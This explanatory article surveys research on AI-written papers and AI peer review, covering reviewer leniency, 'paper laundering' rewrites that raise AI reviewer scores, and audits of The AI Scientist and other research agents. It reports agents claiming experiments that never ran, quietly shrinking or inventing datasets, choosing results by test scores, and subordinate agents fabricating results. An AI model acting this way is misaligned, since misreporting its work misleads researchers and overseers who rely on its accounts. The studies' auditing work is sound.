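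These error rates come from human-written papers, and many of the papers that ICLR rejects fall just short of acceptance. The reviewer might reject crude AI-written papers more often. With its usual prompt, it rejected all three manuscripts submitted to the ICBINB workshop, and the developers agreed that none was good enough for the main conference. When they adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, the reviewer accepted one of the three, the same one that the workshop's reviewers liked. That is encouraging, though picking one at random would have matched the workshop's reviewers a third of the time.

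The reviewer's strictness also depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. In a smaller test of single reviews, the false acceptance rate was 45%. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain lowered it to 18%, while an instruction to accept when uncertain raised it to 88%. The stricter version had almost the same false acceptance rate as the human committee and a lower false rejection rate (41% against 52%), although these figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points. The developers kept the original prompt because balanced accuracy hardly changed. An AI reviewer's decision to accept a paper is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has calibrated the reviewer's threshold. Comparing scores from the same reviewer is more meaningful, because a general leniency affects all the papers.

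### Do newer models write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues use such a comparison to claim that The AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying models do. They ran the system with 11 LLMs, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and plotted the automated reviewer's scores against each model's release date. Each template-free result is an average over six papers, two for each of three ideas, and each template-based result covers three, one per idea. Even if every model ran in both versions, the total is 99 papers.

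The correlation has a p-value below 0.00001, meaning that if release date and score were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because papers by the same model on the same ideas are not independent. With 11 independent points, a correlation in which release date accounts for half of the variation in scores would have a p-value of about 0.015, which is still statistically significant but much weaker evidence. The published figure therefore probably counts papers or reviews individually.

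Some of the improvement is probably real. Newer models write working code more often, and a system cannot report a good experiment if its program crashes. When the developers read the template-based papers, they ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, GPT-4o second and Llama-3.1 405B last. The automated reviewer gave scores that broadly matched this ranking, so it can evidently detect large differences in quality.

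Newer models improved at both science and writing, so the scores cannot show how much each contributed to the trend. The scores also do not show that the trend will continue until the papers meet a conference's standards. The same reviewer rated papers from the best recent models as only approaching borderline quality for a workshop. OpenAI made the reviewer and five of the 11 models, so a preference for familiar prose could have affected the results. Human experts could test the trend by scoring a few dozen of these papers without knowing which model wrote them.

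### Optimising for the judge

The problem gets worse when a system uses an AI reviewer's scores to choose or revise its papers. Suppose the AI reviewer's scores and human scores for a system's drafts both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. If the system writes 20 drafts and keeps the one the AI reviewer scores highest, that draft's AI score will be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected human score will be only r × 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.93 if r is 0.5 and 0.28 if r is 0.15. In the second case, most of the apparent gain would be specific to the AI reviewer.

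Revision can do more damage than selection, because the system can change whatever the reviewer complains about, even if the complaint is unsound. ScientistTwo showed signs of this when, after a second round of simulated review, its acceptance rate rose with its own reviewer but fell with an outside one. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers through repeated AI review, states that any improvement can be interpreted only if the reviewer is valid. In two of its three set-ups, the AI reviewer both guides the revisions and scores the results. In the third, the system revises using a fixed self-review prompt and never sees the reviewer's scores, so those scores are a fairer measure of progress.

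A system can also get better reviews because it shares habits with an AI reviewer, even if it wasn't optimised for that reviewer. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. The generated papers looked complete, but an LLM had predicted the results instead of running experiments. A reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of these papers and 49% of the human ones. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 as the reviewer, so it was not just DeepSeek favouring its own writing.

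Human judges who saw the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had most favoured the LLM's paper preferred the human paper in 57% of comparisons and the LLM's in 33%. The AI reviewer was most likely to have made mistakes on these pairs, so the result does not show how often humans would disagree with it in general. The acceptance of papers with made-up results is more worrying. Human reviewers also judge mainly from the text and might have missed some of the fabrication too, but a high score from an AI reviewer does not show that anyone did the research.

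*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Reviews written with LLM help at first seemed especially lenient towards papers written with LLM help. Accounting for paper quality showed that this was because these reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar leniency when GPT-5-mini rated 1,441 conference papers. The model inflated the ratings of weaker papers, while its ratings of stronger papers were closer to those of human reviewers.

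If an AI system's papers are mostly weak, their scores will be too high under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If LLMs are simply too lenient, developers can correct the scores by testing the reviewer on weak human papers. If LLMs prefer LLM-style writing, developers would have to test the reviewer on AI-written papers that humans have also scored.

### Changing the words but not the science

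In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an author could raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave an LLM a paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite in a single prompt. This method, which they call paper laundering, cost about 25 cents per paper and involved no new experiments. They tried every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on 60 papers from ICLR 2026.

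The rewrites scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly all 24 conditions. By comparison, The AI Scientist's scores from a different AI reviewer rose by less than one point when its developers allowed eight times as many experiments. A rewrite that takes little effort can therefore raise scores by an amount that looks like real progress.

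Clearer writing is an improvement that human reviewers might reward too, but the rewrites mostly added hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust". Some of the larger edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support, which should have lowered the scores. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When an LLM polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to their acceptance threshold of 6.

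### Many reviews, few opinions

AI reviewers tend to make similar mistakes, which limits how much averaging their reviews can reduce error. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for the same 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. GPT's scores averaged 7.3, Claude's 6.1 and the human reviewers' 4.3. The AI reviewers also repeated stock phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

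With only 60 papers, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Li and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.50 between their AI reviewer's scores and human scores on 100 ICLR papers. Half of those papers had clearly low human scores and half had clearly high ones, and leaving out the middle inflates the correlation. The true figure for ordinary submissions is probably between 0.15 and 0.50.

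In a larger comparison, Baumann and colleagues used actual reviews from ICLR 2026 to test how well human and AI scores predicted final decisions. They studied 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one review that a detector classified as AI-generated. Across all possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score in 82% of pairs and the higher average AI score in 71%. AI scores were therefore quite informative, but less so than human scores. The test somewhat favours humans, because most papers had more human reviews to average and the human scores influenced the decisions.

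Baumann and colleagues argue that errors shared by AI reviewers are more dangerous than the inconsistency of human reviewers. Human mistakes partly cancel out across a committee, and an author who learns to please one reviewer gains little with the next. If every conference used similar models, one rewriting strategy could work at all of them. This objection also applies to The AI Scientist's reviewer, which generates five reviews from the same model with the same prompt. Averaging them reduces random variation but cannot correct a bias that all five share.

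### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers seem much better at criticizing papers than at judging them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's highest-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

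The AI reviewers had some advantages over the human ones. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine, so they could leave out their weaker points. They could also inspect a paper's code where it was available, which suggests that AI reviewers of AI-written papers would be more useful if they had access to more than the manuscript. Their main weaknesses were that they knew too little about the conventions of particular subfields, lost track of long papers, and exaggerated minor problems. They also repeated each other more than humans did, with 21% of criticisms overlapping between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two humans. Journals had published all 82 papers, so the study does not show whether the AI reviewers could have distinguished them from bad ones.

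The clearest advantages of AI reviewers are speed and cost. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference generated its nearly 23,000 AI reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own review. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors.

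Respondents also thought that the AI reviews made more technical errors and paid too much attention to minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the answers. The organisers left scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews, and human committees made every decision.

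Authors can also use AI feedback before submitting. In January 2026, ICML offered authors a Google tool that reviewed about 4,500 papers, usually within about half an hour. ICML kept the comments hidden from its reviewers. Li and colleagues found that such feedback can improve papers as well as raise their scores. When an LLM revised its rejected papers in response to AI reviews, human judges saw an improvement on 81 of the 174 issues that changes to the text could fix.

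### Experiments in progress

NeurIPS is running a randomised experiment at its 2026 conference to test whether LLMs help people write better reviews. For each paper, a participating reviewer works without AI, uses an LLM freely, or uses one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. Reviewers and authors must both agree to take part. The experiment will not test whether an LLM can judge a paper alone, and no results appear to be public yet.

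EMNLP, a language-processing conference, is testing AI reviews without using them to decide which papers to accept. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors see an AI review only after the rebuttal period and then rate its accuracy and relevance. Authors are well placed to notice when a review misreads their paper, but less likely to admit that a harsh criticism is fair.

Neither experiment focuses on AI-written papers. Agents4Science came closest to doing so in 2025, but human experts read only the papers that its LLM reviewers had already rated highly. AutoResearch 2026, the proposed NeurIPS workshop with a track for AI-written research, planned to publish AI and human reviews of the same submissions along with the final decisions. Authors would choose whether to receive the AI reviews, so the sample might not be representative. Researchers could still use the reviews to measure an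 AI reviewer's false acceptance rate on AI-written papers, instead of assuming that it matches the rate for human-written papers.

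## What turns up when the code, data and citations are checked?

Reviewers, whether human or AI, mostly judge a manuscript without running its code. Yamada and colleagues annotated the three manuscripts they sent to the ICBINB workshop line by line, scored them as a conference reviewer would, and read the code behind the results. From this audit, they concluded that none of the three was good enough for ICLR's main track, an unusually frank assessment by developers of their own system.

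### The paper that passed

"Compositional Regularization" asks whether a change to training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network reads an arithmetic expression such as "3+4" or "7*2" and has to output its value. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal summary, the hidden state, after each one. The manuscript adds a penalty for large changes in this summary:

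total loss = prediction error + λ × average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A hidden state that changes gradually was meant to build up the value of an expression from its parts. The manuscript barely explains why it would, and both the workshop's reviewers and the developers criticised it for that.

Raising λ made the penalised changes smaller, but accuracy on the test expressions stayed about the same or fell. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of them right. The manuscript concludes that forcing a network to be compositional may conflict with the main goal of its training. The system's original proposal also included machine translation and semantic parsing, but the finished paper covers only arithmetic.

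The code casts doubt on this conclusion. Before the LSTM reads a symbol, the network converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program penalised differences between the embeddings of neighbouring symbols, not between successive hidden states as the manuscript described. It therefore pushed the network to represent "3" and "+" in similar ways. Yamada and colleagues treat the discrepancy mainly as confusing terminology, but the reviewer who gave the paper its highest score praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", which the program did not implement.

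A more serious problem was that the test data overlapped with the training data. The manuscript says that the network had not seen the 200 test expressions during training, but the program drew both sets from the same small pool and did not remove duplicates. The developers regenerated the data ten times and report that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

Almost all of the test expressions probably also appeared in the training data. The digits 1 to 9 and the two operators in the developers' check allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions, and the program drew 1,000 training examples from them. The chance that a given expression never appeared in training is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The 57% figure makes sense if the developers counted each repeated test expression only once, because 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, or about 57% of 200.

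Yamada and colleagues say that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results, which seems too mild. The paper is about how well networks handle new expressions, but its test contained hardly any. The experiment therefore could not have detected a benefit, so its negative result is uninformative.

Other faults were visible in the manuscript. It credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper. Sakana AI called this kind of error embarrassing. Another reference lists "Mentor" as an author. The text also says that adding attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, made little difference. But the paper's figure shows 100% accuracy with attention, well above the plain LSTM. When the developers reran the comparison with the numbers 10 to 19, the network with attention scored 56% and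 the plain LSTM 0%.

All these faults remained after human selection. The team had chosen one idea from 25, one experiment from eight and one draft from 24, and one criterion was that the code implement the idea correctly. In an internal review, the team gave the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission and 4 as a conference submission.

### Results without experiments

The second manuscript is about whether wrong labels in the training data make a network overconfident. A well-calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. According to the manuscript, wrong labels damage calibration, and temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a network's confidence, helps only slightly.

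The system wrote code for a correction called temperature scaling but never ran the experiment. The developers think the model writing the paper saw this code and the original plan, and treated the experiment as finished. The manuscript also reports that robust loss functions had little effect, though no experiment tested this, and that photographs of house numbers gave consistent results, though no figure shows them. The text gives a calibration error of up to 0.35, but the figure peaks at about 0.24. The manuscript reports 100 training passes through the data, but the program made only 20 or 30.

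The developers published reports from two workshop reviewers, who each gave this paper a 3, a clear rejection. One complained that it looked like a late draft, with question marks in place of citations, and could not tell what effect temperature scaling had. The reviewer was right to question this part of the paper, but could have learned only from the code that the experiment was never run.

The third manuscript was about recognising crop pests in photographs. Sakana AI said in 2025 that all three might qualify for a workshop, but Yamada and colleagues later judged them less favourably.

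The system's numbers are often more reliable than its account of them. The developers also examined a paper by the template-based version about a new design for diffusion models. The main results matched the experiment logs exactly, including the rounding. But the paper called an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement", even though lower is better on that measure. The system also had no information about its hardware, so it made up the type of graphics processor and got it wrong. Yamada and colleagues advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their findings at face value.

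### An outside test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the original template-based system. They asked it to reduce recommender systems' energy use, and gave it a simple recommendation program, a dataset of film ratings and two example ideas. The system used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o as its LLM. A third-year computer science student set it up and ran the experiments.

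The researchers supplied two example ideas and the system added ten. It rated all 12 as novel, although several were well known. One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation, which aims to save energy by testing a method on fewer splits of the data. Papers using that exact name were available on Semantic Scholar, the search engine the system uses, but the system did not identify the idea as existing work or cite those papers.

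Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but tested the wrong thing. In a test of e-fold cross-validation, the system planned to try two, three, four and five splits but left the number fixed at two. It also reported that e-fold gave better results without rerunning the standard method for comparison. Beel and colleagues point out that better results are impossible, because the technique can only save energy.

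The seven successful experiments produced seven manuscripts. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript had five references, and only five of the 34 references in total dated from 2020 or later. One manuscript claimed to save energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. The researchers compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

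They were still impressed by the price. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in LLM fees and took about 25 hours of human work after installation, mostly by the student. The system's built-in reviewer correctly rejected all seven but missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that conferences had accepted. The later reviewer, by contrast, is too lenient.

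This was a small test with one dataset, one template and one LLM, so the 42% failure rate is only a rough estimate. But the developers' own results with GPT-4o were no better, with 43 finished papers from 154 ideas across their three templates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 81. The choice of LLM evidently matters a lot, and GPT-4o had particular trouble with LaTeX.

The template-free version addresses several of these complaints through its tree search, repeated runs and checks on figures, and it can load public datasets. Its references are also more recent. "Compositional Regularization" has only eight, but five date from 2020 or later. The novelty check has improved less, and Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still fail to detect that an idea already exists and write a paper about it.

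### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

Beel and colleagues found many errors by reading the manuscripts closely. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults in the research process that might not be visible in the paper. They tested the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that can work alone or with human feedback.

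LLMs may have memorised published results on familiar benchmarks, so the researchers invented a new task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because they had created the data, the researchers knew what an honest result would look like.

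Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks, as a developer might by testing a face-recognition program only on well-lit studio portraits. They prepared 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to pick four. When The AI Scientist could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

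Easy datasets make a paper's accuracy look impressive, but existing methods also score high on them, which makes those methods harder to beat. The AI Scientist's tendency to choose easy datasets therefore wouldn't necessarily make a new method look better than older ones. But readers would learn little about how the method handles difficult cases.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process. To detect it, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the program had learned the wrong answers from the test data.

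Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. Luo and colleagues found that in these five runs it had used only part of the dataset or invented its own. Agent Laboratory slightly exceeded the limit in one run, after using part of the data, and invented a dataset in another. It didn't disclose either change in its papers, and The AI Scientist sometimes left out such changes too. Readers of those papers would have thought the scores came from the full, original test.

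This experiment could not have detected a leak like the one in "Compositional Regularization", because the researchers supplied data already divided into training and test sets. In that paper, the system generated the data itself and failed to keep the two sets apart. The finding that neither system looked at the test data is therefore reassuring only when someone else prepares the data.

Misuse of metrics means choosing a measure that makes the result look better. If 5% of patients have a disease, a test that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but useless. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many different shapes and the other to examples with many colours. They then altered the test labels so that results would look worse on one measure than on the other.

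The experiment showed no sign that the systems chose the more flattering measure on purpose, but their choices were often arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but reported both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist reported something other than these two measures, such as its training loss, in 16 of its 40 runs. With only ten runs in each condition, the experiment could have missed occasional misuse.

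The most worrying results concern reporting only the best of many runs. Suppose someone tries 20 worthless methods on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each method should score 50% on average, but the best of the 20 will average about 59% by luck. To avoid this, researchers normally choose between methods using separate validation data and save the test data for one final measurement.

Luo and colleagues took five completed experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose the worst-ranked experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The test scores clearly influenced both systems' choices, but influenced The AI Scientist's much more strongly.

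The reversed scores were artificial, and validation and test results rarely conflict so sharply in real experiments. The study therefore doesn't show how much this bias inflates the results in a typical paper. But the effect should grow with the number of attempts, and a longer search raised The AI Scientist's review scores.

### What auditors gain from logs and code

The same researchers tested whether an LLM auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one condition the auditor saw only the paper and the task description, and in the other it also saw the code and the logs of the whole process.

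| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the best of many runs | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. The study's design may partly explain this. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples. For leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs but not the manuscript. If the manuscript stayed the same, no auditor could have found the fault by reading it. The improvement for the other two faults is better evidence, because most of those examples presumably came from the systems' own work.

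Even with everything available, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. An audit like this can help people decide which papers to examine, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for rejecting a paper. Newer LLMs would probably do better.

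The study had no human auditors, so it doesn't show how much logs and code would help an expert. The developers' audit suggests they would help a great deal, since reading one short function was enough to find the overlap in the test data. Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. The logs could reveal selective reporting only if they also included abandoned runs.

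Outsiders carried out both of these studies, which covered systems from 2024 and 2025. For newer systems, much of the evidence comes from developers, as with Google's audit of ScientistTwo. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares four systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, but relies on automated reviews by several models. The most convincing audit would give outsiders the same access to logs and failed runs that developers have, because outsiders have less reason to overlook a problem.

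### Which faults are likely to disappear

Better models should reduce some of these faults more than others, but the evidence is uneven because nobody has applied the same audit to several generations of systems.

| Fault | Could a reader of the manuscript catch it? | Is it becoming less common? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed experiments, placeholder text | Yes, if the system submits the paper at all | Yes; newer models write working code more often |
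| Wrong or invented references | Yes, by looking them up | Probably; about 1% of ScientistTwo's references before correction |
| Text that contradicts a figure | Yes, by comparing them | Probably, as models get better at reading images |
| Claimed experiments that never ran | Sometimes, if the results are missing; the code or logs can confirm it | Unclear |
| A description that doesn't match the program | Rarely; it usually takes the code | Still common; 11 of 49 ScientistTwo papers before correction |
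| Test data that overlaps with training data | Occasionally, by counting the possible examples | Unclear |
| A dataset that the system shrank or replaced | Only if the score is implausible | Unclear |
| Reporting the best of many runs | Hardly ever; it takes the full logs | Not automatically; it comes from how the system selects results |

A careful reader could have suspected the overlap in "Compositional Regularization". The paper gives single-digit expressions as examples and reports a training set of 1,000, but the digits 1 to 9 allow only 324 such expressions, even with all four basic operators. The workshop reviewers' criticisms that the developers published do not mention this.

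Unlike the other faults, selective reporting could get worse with a more capable model. A faster system that writes working code can try more methods, and if it compares them on the test data, the best result will owe more to luck. In principle, a system can easily avoid this by choosing a method without using the test scores and then testing it once at the end, but the systems that Luo and colleagues examined did not.

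## Can agents do open-ended research, or do they vary what exists?

A paper without coding errors or invented references can still add nothing, because someone has already answered its question or nobody needs the answer. To produce worthwhile papers without help, an agent has to choose its own questions and judge what its results mean. This kind of research is open-ended because the agent has no fixed score to measure its progress.

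### Why a score makes research easier to automate

When a task has a score, an agent can work by trial and error. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model, and a program measures whether each change helped. A bad idea wastes one short run, and the agent can keep a good one without explaining why it works. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen tests and demonstrations with automatic scoring, and agents have beaten human experts in several of them. ScientistTwo improved published methods with a more elaborate version of the same loop.

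Nobody can score a research question in this way. Its value depends on what other researchers already know and what they would do with the answer, and it may take them months or years to find out. Results are also hard to judge. If an experiment shows no effect, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may have been too weak, and the numbers can look the same in both cases. The researcher has to decide whether to build a better test, change the idea or give up.

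### Why novelty is hard to measure

An idea is new only if nobody has already published it, including in another field or under another name. A literature search can therefore show that an idea is old, but failing to find earlier work doesn't fully prove that the idea is new.

People who judge novelty also disagree. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people rated research ideas for "global novelty", and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged only 0.14. They agreed more on "local novelty", with an average correlation of 0.42, presumably because it is easier to compare an idea with a limited set of papers than with a whole field. If 0.14 is typical, the average ratings of two three-person panels would have a correlation of about 0.33. Each panel would need roughly 24 people to raise that correlation to 0.8.

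*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals by six LLMs with papers that researchers published in 2026. A proposal unlike any of these papers may take a good direction that nobody has tried, or one that researchers had reason to avoid. People therefore rated a sample with equal numbers of proposals and papers, and gave the proposals lower marks on most measures.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

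In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran a large blind comparison of research ideas about language processing, some written by experts and others by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Expert reviewers rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel than those written by experts.

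Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether those ideas led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, without revealing who had written it. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the agent 24. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts, who had access to the code, wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

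The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas at both stages:

| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the agent's ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, while those of the experts' ideas fell only on the overall score. This difference was statistically significant on all four measures. The agent's ideas ended up scoring lower than the experts' ideas, but with 43 projects that gap could be due to chance. The gap is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the agent's early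 lead disappeared, but only suggests that its ideas were worse.

The way the agent selected its proposals may explain part of the drop. It chose them from thousands of candidates by judging only the written proposals, which favours ideas that sound effective whether or not they work. Reviewers at that stage also had to guess whether the ideas would work, and their early scores poorly predicted the later ones for both groups.

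Poor execution is a less likely explanation. The people who carried out the agent's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for following the idea and for code quality. However, the experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations behind current models, and nobody has published a repeat on this scale with a newer one.

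### Disguised copying

Reviewers can also overrate an idea's novelty because they do not recognise its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 LLM-written research documents instead of rating them. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Some of the copied work had already passed several filters and expert review.

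Automated plagiarism detectors proved inadequate. This is unsurprising if an LLM describes an old method in new words, because a program that looks for matching phrases won't detect that the steps are the same. A reviewer who hasn't read the original paper will probably miss it too.

People also reinvent methods unknowingly and sometimes copy them on purpose, so the 24% would be more informative alongside an equally thorough search of human proposals. It is still a reason to doubt high novelty ratings from reviewers who did not look for a source, including those in the 2024 comparison. Gupta and Pruthi used the code Si had released for generating proposals.

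### Agents on the questions of unpublished papers

In the idea studies, people ran the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents could handle the whole project when given a good question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS 2026 submission that was not yet public, then asked the submission's authors to grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent could not find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

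One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen, so the agent had to design an alarm that used the model's internal workings.

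Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, inside a general-purpose program called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on the LLM, a separate budget for graphics processors, full internet access, and six days to work, including a 24-hour extension. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific advice.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers who wrote the original papers praised the agents' literature reviews, found a few minor results interesting and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6.

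The agents first tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When the results were weak, they dropped the ideas, starting with the most ambitious. If an experiment is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one such experiment will discard 70% of the ideas that would have worked.

The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no signal inside the model could improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original TabPFN paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent proposed a simpler alarm instead, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

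AI reviewers read the agents' drafts repeatedly and raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed a better experiment or a new approach. David Africa, who co-wrote the personality paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both runs ended with more than half of the LLM budget unspent.

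Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better score. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. This is a clear improvement on The AI Scientist, which wrote a manuscript reporting an experiment that nobody had run.

### The second model and the limits of two cases

A weak supporting program could have held the agents back. To check this, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding tool. The new agent used a real dataset with a distribution shift, which was better than relying almost entirely on artificial shifts. Otherwise it made similar mistakes, running underpowered experiments and contributing nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left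 when it started writing.

The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Claude alone caused the failures, but it covered only one of the two questions. Two rejections out of two are very weak evidence of the true success rate, since the 95% interval runs from 0% to 84%. The logs are better evidence because they show the same pattern of hasty decisions in each run.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. No one gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents compare with a person under the same limits. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report finding nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have released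 most of the material for others to check.

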